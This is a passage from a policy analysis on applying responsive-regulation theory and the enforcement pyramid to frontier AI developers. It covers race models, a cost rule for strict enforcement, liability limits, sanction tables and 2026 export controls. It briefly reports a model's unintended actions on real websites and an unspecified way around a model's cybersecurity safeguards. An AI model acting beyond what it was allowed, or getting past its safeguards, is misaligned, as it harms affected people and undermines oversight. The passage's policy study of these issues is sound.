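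In that middle range, restraint also depends on how soon each company can see what the other is doing. A company that secretly speeds up builds a lead until its rival finds out. If safety research moves at half of full speed, an 81-day delay allows a hidden lead worth about 40 days of work at full speed. The longest delay at which restraint still holds depends heavily on the danger. With one set of the paper's sample values and a constant disaster rate, that limit is 0.61 time units (the units are arbitrary) if the rate is 0.9, but only 0.09 if the rate is 0.6. In this example, the companies can tolerate slower monitoring when the disaster rate is higher.

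In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies worry only about their own profits, and they know how large the risk is. Real companies disagree about the size of the risk, and one that thinks it is small will race. The model also has no regulator. If a company cheats, its rival punishes it by starting to race, which may be what the public wants to avoid. An agency could use the paper's advice on early disclosure without relying on that threat.

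*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, notes that most models of AI development also assume that the winner takes everything. It adds that shared safety testing or an agreement to share very large profits could make the contest less extreme. The size of the prize matters a great deal in the reworked version of Scholz's example, where a 0.7 percent chance of winning $100 million was enough to make a violation worthwhile. If the prize were $10 million, the chance would have to exceed 3.4 percent.

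## What happens to the pyramid when the first lapse may be unrecoverable?

A regulator that plays tit-for-tat learns which firms will cheat by letting them do so once. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted this because recalcitrant firms are hard to identify in advance, and *The Benign Big Gun* calls this the "suck it and see" quality of tit-for-tat.

The agency therefore gets its information by accepting the harm from a firm's first lapse. In Scholz's pollution example, that harm was 25 tons of hydrocarbons for each firm that cheated, and the agency could use what it learned for as long as the firm stayed in business. This approach makes sense only if the harm is tolerable and the agency can still use the information afterwards. If the first lapse lets intruders steal a model that then helps someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, the agency learns too late to help the victims.

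### What the critics wrote

Baldwin and Black's (2008) *Really Responsive Regulation* begins its discussion of criticisms of the pyramid with catastrophic risk. It says that when a regulator is controlling "potentially catastrophic risks", escalating level by level may not be feasible, and going straight to the higher levels may be the appropriate reaction. The paper hedges both points and gives no test for which risks qualify. A footnote adds the familiar counterargument that trying persuasion first makes a regulator seem fair.

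Gunningham and Sinclair take a firmer position in *Smart regulation*, describing two situations in which a regulator should not escalate gradually even if it could. The first is a "serious risk of imminent irreversible loss or catastrophic damage", where they consider gradual escalation too risky. In the second, the regulator has only one chance to influence the firm, as with small employers that inspectors can rarely visit. A tougher first response may then be justified, particularly if the risk is high.

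The theft of a dangerous model fits both Baldwin and Black's wording and Gunningham and Sinclair's exception. A skipped safety test creates a potentially catastrophic risk, so it fits Baldwin and Black's wording. Gunningham and Sinclair's exception might not cover it, because nobody can say that disaster is imminent when the model hasn't been tested. Braithwaite would presumably start with a conversation, as he would even for nuclear safety breaches unless there were compelling reasons not to.

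Baldwin and Black also report an objection from the legal scholar Karen Yeung. Because a responsive regulator bases its response on how well a firm cooperates, it can treat a firm that causes widespread harm gently and one that resists over something minor severely. An AI company that apologizes for losing a dangerous model could therefore stay at the base of the pyramid while another faces tougher sanctions for arguing about a late report.

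Baldwin and Black think risk analysis may favor starting higher up the pyramid even for risks that are not catastrophic. They do not say how large the risk has to be, but a simple calculation can give a rough answer.

### A rule for starting strict

A regulator should start strict with a firm when

e × h × k × L > C

- e is the share of firms that would exploit leniency.
- h is the chance that one exploited round causes a disaster.
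- k is the part of that risk that a strict start removes.
- L is the loss from a disaster.
- C is the cost of strictness for each firm.

Trusting a firm leads to disaster only if the firm exploits the trust, which has probability e, and the exploited round then goes wrong, which has probability h. If a disaster causes a loss of L, the average loss from trusting one firm for one round is e × h × L. A strict start prevents a fraction k of this loss. It also causes a loss of C for every firm, including the honest ones, through officials' time, legal fees, delayed products and lost goodwill.

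Suppose, for illustration, that e is 5 percent, h is 0.1 percent, k is 50 percent and C is $20 million. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, a strict start prevents an average loss of $25 million per firm, which is more than the $20 million it costs. If a disaster would cost only $1 billion, the average loss prevented falls to $25,000, and the regulator should begin with persuasion. Of these values, only e has a source, which is Bowles's impression of American firms under wartime price controls.

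With the other values fixed, the rule also gives the smallest h that would justify a strict start.

| Loss from a disaster (L) | Smallest h that justifies a strict start |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 80% |
| $10 billion | 8% |
| $100 billion | 0.8% |
| $1 trillion | 0.08% |
| $10 trillion | 0.008% |

For most regulation, the rule leads to the same conclusion as Ayres and Braithwaite's. It leads to a different one only when the possible loss is enormous or an exploited round is very likely to end in disaster. For a $1 billion loss, for example, a strict start would be worthwhile only if at least four out of five exploited rounds ended in disaster.

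Their worry about the expense of punishment also applies less to AI. An agency that started strict with thousands of restaurants would soon run out of inspectors. Starting strict with eight developers would cost $160 million a round in this example, and the companies would probably bear most of that.

The value of k is less certain than it looks, because strictness can provoke resistance. If strict treatment halves the risk from each firm that evades but angers enough managers to raise the share of evaders from 5 to 10 percent, the regulator has spent $20 million per firm without reducing the total risk. The Australian survey is weakly reassuring, because companies that expected more severe enforcement felt a stronger duty to obey the law.

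The rule also gives a rare, enormous loss the same weight as a common, small one with the same average. A society that could not recover from the enormous loss has reason to give it more weight, which would favor strictness at a lower h.

### How well does anyone know h?

Specialists disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Even if they agreed, a regulator could not use their estimates to determine the risk from one skipped test, because the estimates usually cover the whole industry over many years.

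Many agencies give each firm a risk score and inspect the highest scorers most closely, but this does not help much either. Gunningham (2015), in *Compliance, Enforcement, and Regulatory Excellence*, warns that such scoring is problematic where an agency can measure only routine compliance failures, not rare events with severe consequences, and gives the financial crisis of 2008–09 as an example. Baldwin and Black add that these systems tend to be backward-looking and concentrate on familiar risks.

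Estimating h from experience would take too long. Suppose eight developers each release a model every three months for ten years, for a total of 320 releases, and a company exploits the regulator's leniency in 5 percent of them, or 16. If none of the 16 causes a disaster, the record is still compatible with an h of up to 17 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, which is 170 times the value in the example. The regulator would also have to know which releases involved exploitation.

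This disagreement can determine whether a strict start is worthwhile. Suppose one adviser tells the regulator that h is 1 percent and another says it is 0.001 percent. With a $1 trillion loss, a strict start is worth $250 million per firm if the first adviser is right and $250,000 if the second is. Even if the regulator thinks the first adviser has only a one in ten chance of being right, the average h is about 0.1 percent, and a strict start is still worth more than it costs.

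This reasoning is easy to abuse, because an official could justify almost any burden by assigning a small probability to a large enough disaster. A regulator that relies on the rule should therefore be able to explain how the breach could lead to the loss it fears, and to lower its estimate when tests show that a model is harmless.

### Why punishment afterwards cannot fill the gap

A threat to ruin any company that causes a disaster might seem to make early strictness unnecessary. The economics of accidents gives a reason to doubt it. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, considers a firm that can spend money on care to make an accident less likely. If it spends x, the probability of an accident is p(x). Society wants the firm to minimize the total cost of care and expected harm:

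x + p(x) × L

A firm can lose no more than its assets, y, and its victims might not sue. If they sue with probability q, the firm minimizes a different sum:

x + p(x) × q × (the smaller of L and y)

Once the loss exceeds the firm's assets, a larger loss makes no difference to the firm. If victims are certain to sue, a company with $200 billion in assets takes the same care to prevent a $1 trillion disaster as to prevent a $200 billion one.

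Suppose this company could spend $50 million on a safety measure that would reduce the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 10,000. The measure is worth $100 million to society but only $20 million to the company, so the company does not buy it. If the company thinks it has an even chance of escaping a lawsuit, that $20 million falls to $10 million. The deterrence trap described earlier came from a low chance of detection, but in Shavell's model the threat is too weak even when the company is certain to be caught.

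Shavell notes that even a large firm's capacity for harm is often great relative to its assets. Limited assets also weaken a firm's motive to buy insurance, because part of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

Shavell wrote about lawsuits by victims, but the same limit applies to fines. Courts can also imprison managers, which threatens more than the company's money, but that penalty does not grow with the size of the disaster either.

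Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) suggests that the law should directly constrain activities that involve significant hazards to health or the environment. In his model, though, the regulator can't observe how much harm each firm might do, so it sets one standard for all firms. The safer firms then spend too much on care and the more dangerous ones too little. Shavell finds that using regulation and lawsuits together is generally best, but if firms' assets are small enough compared with the harm, the threat of a lawsuit adds nothing to the standard.

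Retaliation also requires a next round. After a large enough disaster, the company may be bankrupt, and the government may be too busy with the emergency to punish anyone. The company's rivals may already have shut down, leaving no one for the punishment to deter.

Punishing the breach before any disaster largely avoids these problems. With h at 0.1 percent and a $1 trillion loss, the expected harm from an exploited round is $1 billion. A company worth $200 billion could pay a fine of that size, though it is 1,000 times the maximum under California's SB 53. The regulator would still have to find out about the breach in time.

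### Most breaches leave other safeguards in place

Defenders of the pyramid can reply that very few violations lead directly to disaster. Most are precursor breaches, which do no serious harm themselves but make later harm more likely. The regulator can learn from these early lapses, just as Scholz's agency learned from a year of extra pollution.

If a company skips testing whether its model can help with biological weapons, h may still be small. The omission would cause a disaster only if the model were dangerous, the company's filters let the dangerous requests through, and someone used the answers successfully before the company withdrew the model. If each of these has a 10 percent chance, and they are independent, h is 0.1 percent.

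The safeguards may not fail independently, because a company that skips tests may also neglect its filters. A rushed launch, for example, can cause both failures. If the filters were certain to fail, h would rise to 1 percent.

When h is small, starting with persuasion adds little risk, provided the regulator soon becomes strict. A hypothetical example is a company that would exploit leniency at each of 40 releases over ten years, where h is 0.1 percent and strict treatment halves the risk.

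| How the regulator treats the company | Chance of a disaster over 40 releases |
|---|---|
| Lenient throughout | 3.9% |
| Lenient once, then strict | 2.03% |
| Strict from the start | 1.98% |

Nearly all the benefit comes from becoming strict at some point rather than from starting strict. But if h were 20 percent, the first lenient round alone would add 10 percentage points to the risk, and becoming strict later could not undo that increase.

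The rule still holds despite this reply, because a lapse that society will almost certainly survive can still be too expensive to allow. The last two rows differ by only 0.05 percentage points, but with a $1 trillion loss that difference is worth about $500 million for a company that is certain to cheat. If only 5 percent of companies would cheat, the average is $25 million per company, the same figure as before.

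The history of nuclear power offers some support for patience. After a near meltdown at an American plant, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which Gunningham and Sinclair rank among the most effective self-regulatory schemes in the world. When some plants resisted, the institute tried education, pressure from other operators and increasingly threatening letters. After five years of frustration, it turned to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant.

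This is their main example of successful escalation, even though a meltdown would be both catastrophic and irreversible. The two positions are consistent if their exception depends on the word "imminent", since a badly run reactor may still have several working safeguards. Braithwaite cites the same study, by Joseph Rees, when he recommends starting with dialogue about nuclear safety.

The five-year wait may have been unsafe even though nothing went wrong. Nuclear engineers could at least estimate the risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI regulators have no comparable data. Nuclear operators also already had a government licence, so even the institute's gentlest advice went to companies that had met a legal standard.

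Early lapses help a regulator only if it discovers and remembers them. *The Benign Big Gun* takes up the political theorist Robert Goodin's advice to "Forgive but never forget". A regulator can end a company's punishment once the company reforms and still watch it more closely at the next release. But if nobody outside the company discovers the lapse, only people inside learn from it, and they may learn that skipping the test did no harm.

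### Sorting violations by what can be undone

The three example violations differ in how much of the harm anyone can undo. So do some close variations on them.

| Violation | What the company can still repair | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| A report arrives ten days late | It can fix its reporting procedure | Ten days of lost warning |
| It skips a test on a model that runs only on its own servers | It can withdraw the model and run the test | Whatever users have already done or learned with the model |
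| It protects a dangerous model badly, but nobody has broken in | It can improve its security | Nothing, if it acts before an intruder does |
| It skips a test and publishes the model's weights | It can remove the download | Other people's copies |
| Intruders steal a dangerous model's weights | It can close the gap they used | The intruders' copy |

The pyramid works unchanged for the late report. The regulator loses little by starting with persuasion, and would learn something useful from a second late report. The unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 probably belong near this end too, since the company described their impact as minimal.

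The skipped test appears twice because how serious it is depends on how the company releases the model. Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. This can be legal and useful, but the company cannot recall a copy once someone else has it. If the test would have shown that the model was dangerous, running it a week after release no longer helps. If the model runs only on the company's own servers, the company can at least stop further use.

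Skipping a test also leaves the regulator without the evidence it needs to judge how serious the breach was. This is a reason to treat a skipped test as more serious than the visible harm alone would justify, at least until someone has run the test.

The security failure has two stages, weak security and then theft. Until somebody breaks in, weak security is a precursor breach that the company can repair completely. But that security may be the last safeguard left, and neither the company nor the regulator knows how long it will hold. A regulator that responds only after the theft can do almost nothing.

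A company that has already committed a breach also deserves less benefit of the doubt than one the regulator has just met. The 5 percent figure for e is the share of exploiters among all firms, and the share among known violators is presumably higher. If it were 50 percent, with the other illustrative values unchanged, an immediate strict response would be worth $250 million per firm for a $1 trillion loss. For a $1 billion loss it would be worth only $250,000, and it would still be better to start with persuasion.

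### Do developers who share the danger need less deterrence?

Unlike factory owners, who can live upwind of their own pollution, the people who run an AI company might not escape a worldwide disaster it caused. This could make leniency safer with AI developers than with polluters, because fewer developers would knowingly exploit it.

In the example with a $1 trillion loss, the argument could change the answer. A strict start is worth its cost only if e is above 4 percent. If sharing the danger reduced e from 5 percent to 1 percent, strictness would prevent an average loss of $5 million per firm, less than its $20 million cost, so the regulator should begin with persuasion.

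But a company bears only part of the expected loss. With h at 0.1 percent, skipping a test imposes an expected loss of $1 billion on society and $200 million on a company with $200 billion in assets. If beating a rival to market is worth $500 million, a company that considers only its own money will skip the test. Its managers would also consider any risk to their own lives, but many disasters would not threaten them. For example, an attack that killed thousands of people in another country might not harm anyone at the company.

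In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, raising the players' own maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent did not make them more careful, which is a further reason for doubt. However, the stakes were far smaller than in a real catastrophe.

Companies also have to recognize the danger before it can restrain them. In an extended version of Shavell's model, limited assets reduce the care firms take, and underestimating the risk reduces it further. If eight developers each make their own estimate of h, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to skip the test, and its estimate is more likely than the others to be too low. By skipping the test, that one company can expose everyone to the risk, however cautious the other seven are.

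The argument is more convincing about motives than about competence, because a company can fear the theft of its model as much as the regulator does and still lack the skill to prevent it.

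## Can a credible top sanction stay in the background for AI developers?

A regulator that wants to be strict before a disaster needs a sanction that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars will take seriously. Ayres and Braithwaite thought the best such sanction is one the regulator almost never uses. They took this idea, the "benign big gun," from the study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, which supports it only weakly.

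### Ninety-six agencies

Grabosky and Braithwaite used statistical methods to group the agencies by how they enforced the law. One group had enormous powers but hardly ever used them, and rarely prosecuted anyone either. Australia's central bank could take over a private bank or seize gold. The Australian Broadcasting Tribunal could close a station by revoking its licence. Other regulators could stop production on an oil rig, or keep a drug or a car off the market after its maker had spent heavily on developing it. *The Benign Big Gun* reports that commentators called the Broadcasting Tribunal's method "regulation by raised eyebrows".

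This pattern led to the prediction that a more severe top sanction leads regulators to handle more cases through persuasion. But Ayres and Braithwaite admit that the data could not show how well the agencies achieved their goals. When Braithwaite presented the theory at the 1989 seminar, he said he meant to be both provocative and tentative.

Regulatory capture could also explain the pattern, as could powers too drastic to use in ordinary cases. Or the agencies may have relied on persuasion because they dealt with a few large, respectable firms, such as banks and broadcasters. Frontier AI developers are also few and large, so an AI regulator's reliance on persuasion would not be evidence that its top sanction was working.

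Braithwaite's 2014 warning about violent sanctions draws on research by Erica Chenoweth and colleagues, who found that nonviolent resistance to governments was twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle. Nonviolent movements with a violent wing also did worse than disciplined nonviolent ones. The benign big gun theory implies that the option of violence should have made those movements stronger, so Braithwaite concludes that the evidence refutes it as a general theory of social action. An AI regulator could face a milder version of the problem if it shut down a popular service over a small breach and lost public support.

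### When the only weapon is too drastic

Ayres and Braithwaite compared an agency whose only power is drastic to a country with nuclear weapons but no conventional forces. Such a country may be more vulnerable than one that can respond in smaller steps.

Suppose breaking a rule would earn a company $120 million. The regulator's only sanction is a ban that would cost the company $10 billion, and the company thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the regulator would dare to use it. The expected loss is $100 million, so the company breaks the rule. If the regulator could instead impose a $300 million fine, and the company saw a 50 percent chance of being fined, the expected loss would be $150 million and the company would comply. The fine deters the company more than the ban does, even though the ban is more than 30 times as severe.

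A harsher ban helps only if it does not become proportionally less likely. A ban that cost $20 billion but had a 0.4 percent chance of being imposed would reduce the expected loss to $80 million.

Milder sanctions can make the top one more believable. If a company has already ignored a warning and two fines, politicians and the public may accept a ban that they would have rejected at the start. If the company now sees a 20 percent chance of a ban that would cost it $10 billion, its expected loss is $2 billion.

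### Bluff, and the first defeat

Deterrence depends on what firms believe, so a regulator can sometimes deter them with less power than it appears to have. Ayres and Braithwaite call this appearance the "image of invincibility". Their main evidence is Keith Hawkins's study of British water pollution inspectors. Courts imposed trivial fines on polluters, so the inspectors talked about the humiliation of a trial instead, and acted as if nothing could stop a prosecution once it had begun. To protect this bluff, they sometimes backed down from cases they might lose.

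Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that an American agency could keep up a bluff for long, because American companies go to court more readily. A bluff about the size of a fine would not work against an AI developer, because its lawyers can look up the maximum.

An agency can build its image more reliably by winning one famous case. *The Benign Big Gun* recommends escalating patiently against a single cheat, with plenty of warning, and then publicizing the result so the rest of the industry learns from it. It also borrows "super-punishments" from economics. These begin with a short, painful period, and the firm can return to normal sooner if it cooperates in its own punishment, much as a defendant can by pleading guilty. The firm's cooperation makes a severe sanction easier for the agency to impose.

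Losing a famous case can destroy an agency's image of invincibility, as Ayres and Braithwaite thought Vietnam and Afghanistan had done for the superpowers. An agency that has never used its top sanction is especially vulnerable, because nobody knows whether the courts will uphold it. In the example of the $10 billion ban, the company complies as long as it thinks the chance of a ban is above 1.2 percent. One court defeat could push every large frontier developer's estimate below that threshold at once, since they would all read the judgment.

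An agency's own officials can also weaken the image. In 1987, the chairman of the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal said that gaps in the law had made it "a toothless tiger". The Tribunal still had severe powers in other areas, and Ayres and Braithwaite wondered whether broadcasters stopped taking those powers seriously too.

### The sanctions that exist now

Frontier AI developers already face several sanctions, from informal requests to the removal of a model from the market.

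| Rung | Who controls it | Maximum penalty or effect | Start date | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal request to limit a release | White House | No stated penalty | No formal start | OpenAI's GPT-5.6, June 2026 |
| Dialogue and binding commitments | European Commission | Company must keep its promises to reduce a risk | August 2, 2026 | None known |
| California fine | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 | None known |
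| New York fine | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027 | Not yet in force |
| Illinois fine | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027 (framework and audit duties start in 2028) | Not yet in force |
| EU fine | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2, 2026 | None known |
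| EU restriction, withdrawal or recall | European Commission | Model leaves the EU market | August 2, 2026 | None known |
| US export controls | Commerce Department | Foreign nationals lose access to a model | Existing power, first used this way in June 2026 | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |

The European part of the table comes closest to Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can hold a structured dialogue with a company before demanding anything. If the company offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make the offer binding. It can request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a company that refuses. A company that expected a model to earn more than the maximum fine might therefore be tempted to pay and keep selling it.

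The state laws rely on fines. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois copied New York's penalties but will also require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. The audits should make violations easier to find but do not increase the fines.

Companies also have less reason to fear state fines if they expect Congress to abolish them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. A draft Senate bill would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

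### What the fines are worth

The state fines are small for any company they cover, and trivial for the largest. The next table compares them with annual revenues of $500 million (California's threshold for a large developer), $10 billion, and $350 billion (about the 2024 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company).

| Annual revenue | Maximum EU fine | Time to earn California's $1 million | Time to earn New York's or Illinois's $3 million |
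|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | €15 million | 18 hours | 53 hours |
| $10 billion | $300 million | 53 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| $350 billion | $10.5 billion | 1.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes |

Repeated violations would cost more. If a company skipped a required test at 40 releases over ten years, and each counted as one violation, New York could fine it up to $118 million in total. That is still less than the $500 million a company gained by beating a rival to market once in the earlier example.

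The maximum EU fine equals at least 11 days of a company's revenue from the previous year, whatever the company's size. If its revenue has since tripled, the company could earn the money back in less than four days.

If a company is certain to be caught, a fine of 3 percent of turnover outweighs a $500 million gain only when its turnover is above $16.7 billion. If the chance of being caught is one in two, turnover has to be above $33 billion. The European fine is therefore most likely to deter large technology companies that earn most of their money from other products. It is a weaker threat to a smaller company that only develops AI, even though that company's models may be just as dangerous.

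These are maximum fines, and regulators usually impose less. But a public finding that a company broke a safety law could drive away customers, and Braithwaite's interviews showed that executives care about their reputations for other reasons too. For a late incident report, the embarrassment and a modest fine are probably enough.

### What happened in the summer of 2026

The most severe sanction any government is known to have used against a frontier developer was a set of export controls, not a penalty under an AI law. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed them on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Fortune (2026) reports that they barred foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers.

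The government imposed export controls because it was worried about a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards against certain cybersecurity uses, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, which describes this as the first known use of export controls of its kind. Anthropic said the problem was narrow and that the government had given it no detailed written support for its position. A senior official blamed the company's reaction to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). On June 30, after working with the government for over two weeks, Anthropic announced that the controls had been relaxed, and it restored access.

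On June 26, while the controls were still in force, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a wider launch in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, and it is how the benign big gun should work, with one severe sanction making the next unnecessary. But OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since both companies had already limited access to their models with the strongest cybersecurity abilities.

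In some ways, the Anthropic case resembles a super-punishment. It was short and painful, and it ended once the company cooperated. By the official's account, the government was also responding to the company's attitude, as Ayres and Braithwaite advise. But they wanted a regulator to give fair warning and escalate one level at a time, and there is no publicly known sanction between discussion and the controls.

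Companies also could not read the standard they had to meet. The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), or by mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration regularly blocks releases based on unspecified criteria. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Companies may ask for permission when the standard is secret, but they cannot learn from it which tests to run.

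Companies also could not be sure that the government was punishing unsafe conduct. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over its attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress, a frequent critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but says the history of conflict makes it hard to trust. Tit-for-tat gives a firm a reason to behave well only if good behavior protects it. If companies think political favor protects them more, they will spend money on lobbying instead of safety.

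The top sanction could also lose its credibility in the first court case. A scheme requiring permits for AI models without plausible statutory backing "would be immediately frustrated by the courts", according to the legal site Just Security. Export controls rest on an existing statute, but using them this way was new. As long as companies cooperate, the government keeps its image of invincibility, but its legal power remains untested.

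### The missing rungs

The American system has a large gap in the middle compared with the six-rung pyramid from the 1992 book. It has persuasion at the base and civil fines of up to $3 million, and the next sanction anyone has used is removing a model from the market. It has no general licence to suspend or revoke, and no published procedure for a short halt.

Different American authorities control different levels of the enforcement pyramid, so a company could also defy one authority repeatedly without moving closer to a sanction from another.

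Sanctions on both sides of the Atlantic leave some gaps. The fines in the table apply to companies, so they do not remove a manager who lacks the skill to keep a dangerous model secure. Withdrawing a model from sale does not stop intruders from stealing it from the company's own computers. To prevent theft, a regulator needs the power to order better security and, if the company cannot provide it, to make the company stop storing the model. The Commission's power to request measures against serious risks might cover better security, at least for models on the European market.

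By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three serious proposals to fill the American gap, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, which would give the regulator something like a licence to withhold. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also make developers liable for harm to others caused by their models' unintended actions. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

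A statute would put the top sanction on firmer legal ground and give one agency several levels of the enforcement pyramid, but it would not make the agency competent. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on one proposal for federal testing before release, says the requirement would be only as binding as the federal testing center's capacity allowed. If the center could not keep up with new models, companies would learn that it rarely had the evidence to stop a release.

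The credibility of a top sanction also depends on how the law is worded. Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The requirement would be especially hard to meet if the developer had skipped a test, because the government would need the evidence that test would have produced.

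### Would a government halt a company it depends on?

Governments have strong reasons not to stop a leading AI developer. President Trump has promised to do "whatever it takes" for the United States to lead the world in AI, and the Defense Department uses AI companies' services on classified systems. European officials would have to consider businesses that might lose a model their American competitors could still use. A developer that knows this may doubt that any government would carry out a threat to stop it.

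The June controls show that the US government will remove a leading model from the market, at least for a few weeks. Doing so was easier because Anthropic's other models remained available and OpenAI had its own contract for classified work. The government was also already in a dispute with Anthropic, so the case is weaker evidence of how it would treat a company it favored. The threat of removal is most believable when it concerns one model and rivals offer a substitute, and much less so when it concerns a whole company or every developer has the same problem.

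### Using a sanction early without using it often

In Ayres and Braithwaite's theory, the top sanction goes unused because firms have several chances to comply before the regulator reaches it. A regulator that must act before a dangerous model causes harm may not have time to give those chances. Suppose eight developers each release four models a year and skip a required test for 5 percent of them. A regulator that stopped every untested model would stop one or two a year. If it used a measure as drastic as the June export controls each time, the top sanction would no longer be in the background.

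A short halt can prevent harm without being a severe punishment. Suppose a safety test takes 21 days, and a company skips it and launches at once. Ten days later, the regulator suspends the model until the company has run the test. The model returns to the market on day 31, having already been on sale for ten days. If the company had run the test first, it would have launched on day 21 and also had ten days of sales by day 31.

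The company has therefore lost no selling time to the halt, though interrupting the service would annoy its customers. It has also reached the market before its rival. To deter the next skipped test, the regulator would have to add a fine or a longer suspension. It could use the short halt routinely and keep the heavier sanctions for companies that skip tests repeatedly.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a similar power. Senior officials could stop or recall a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The group expects officials would rarely need this power, because companies would also have to write conditions for stopping into their own safety frameworks. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would lose about $82 million if an order stopped all its sales for 72 hours, 27 times the maximum fine in New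 York. Stopping one model would cost less, but a regulator that made mistakes would still quickly lose the industry's trust.

A short halt works only while the company still controls the model. If the company plans to publish the weights, the regulator has to check the model and act before publication. The record of the 96 Australian agencies is somewhat encouraging. Drug and vehicle safety regulators could keep a product off the market before it had hurt anyone, and they were among the agencies that hardly ever used their greatest powers. Manufacturers knew they had to satisfy the regulator before they could sell anything. But a drug company earns little from a drug it cannot sell, whereas an AI company can use an unreleased model for its own research.

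## How can enforcement be graded where one failure may be catastrophic?

Nuclear, aviation and workplace safety regulators enforce their rules in graded steps, although a single failure in any of these fields can kill many people. They settle most cases near the base of the pyramid, but the size of the risk determines much of their first response, whereas Ayres and Braithwaite's inspectors always began with persuasion.

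### How the nuclear regulator grades a plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors and has graded them since 2000 under its Reactor Oversight Process (ROP). According to the NRC's *ROP Framework*, each plant's operator reports every three months on performance indicators such as how often the reactor has shut down unexpectedly. NRC inspectors, some of whom work at the plant permanently, check those figures and look for problems that the figures would not show.

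Staff then give every indicator and every inspection finding a color. Green means the problem hardly matters, and white, yellow and red mark increasing danger. For most reactor safety findings, the color depends on how much the problem adds to the yearly chance of core damage. The colors determine which of five columns the plant belongs in, and the column determines the NRC's response. The table shows the usual result of a single finding.

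| Finding | Added yearly chance of core damage | Column | NRC's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | Routine inspections |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 2 | An extra inspection of the cause |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 3 | A broader extra inspection |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | 4 | An inspection of the whole plant, with headquarters involved |

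Several lesser problems can together move a plant into a higher column. The NRC puts plants whose performance it finds unacceptable in the fifth column and does not let them run.

Most movement between columns happens near the bottom of the scale. The NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process* lists Salem 2, a reactor in New Jersey, in column 2 because one indicator turned white in the spring of 2016, and the NRC added one inspection to the routine ones. A plant returns to column 1 once it has fixed the cause and satisfied the inspectors, much as Ayres and Braithwaite would advise.

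But the NRC sometimes skips levels. A single red finding sends a plant straight to column 4, no matter how cooperative its managers are. This happened to Browns Ferry 1 in Alabama in 2011, after a valve in one of its cooling systems failed.

Fines play only a small part in this system. The NRC used to rely on them more, but they often came long after the violation and cost much less than the repairs. It now generally reserves them for conduct that can hide problems, such as retaliating against workers who raise safety concerns or willfully misreporting information. It responds to the problems themselves mainly with extra inspections.

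The NRC also shortened the time between ratings. Its previous system rated each reactor about once every two years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*, and a bad rating led to little except observation. The Dresden plant in Illinois was on the NRC's watch list for nearly eight of that system's last ten years. In Scholz's model, a firm has more reason to comply when the rounds, here the periods between ratings, are shorter.

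### The hole at Davis-Besse

On March 5, 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which wasn't designed for the job, was still holding in the reactor's pressure. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* notes that the workers found the cavity by chance while repairing a cracked nozzle. The NRC later estimated that the chance of core damage in the year before the discovery was about 6 in 1,000, which is 60 times the threshold for a red finding.

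According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the nuclear industry had already considered this type of failure in 1993. It judged the failure unlikely because it expected somebody to notice a leak before the acid did much damage, and the NRC agreed.

The plant's good record made matters worse. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions because it considered the owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer (GAO 2004). Easing off on firms with good records is central to responsive regulation, but it is dangerous when the record does not measure the hazard that matters.

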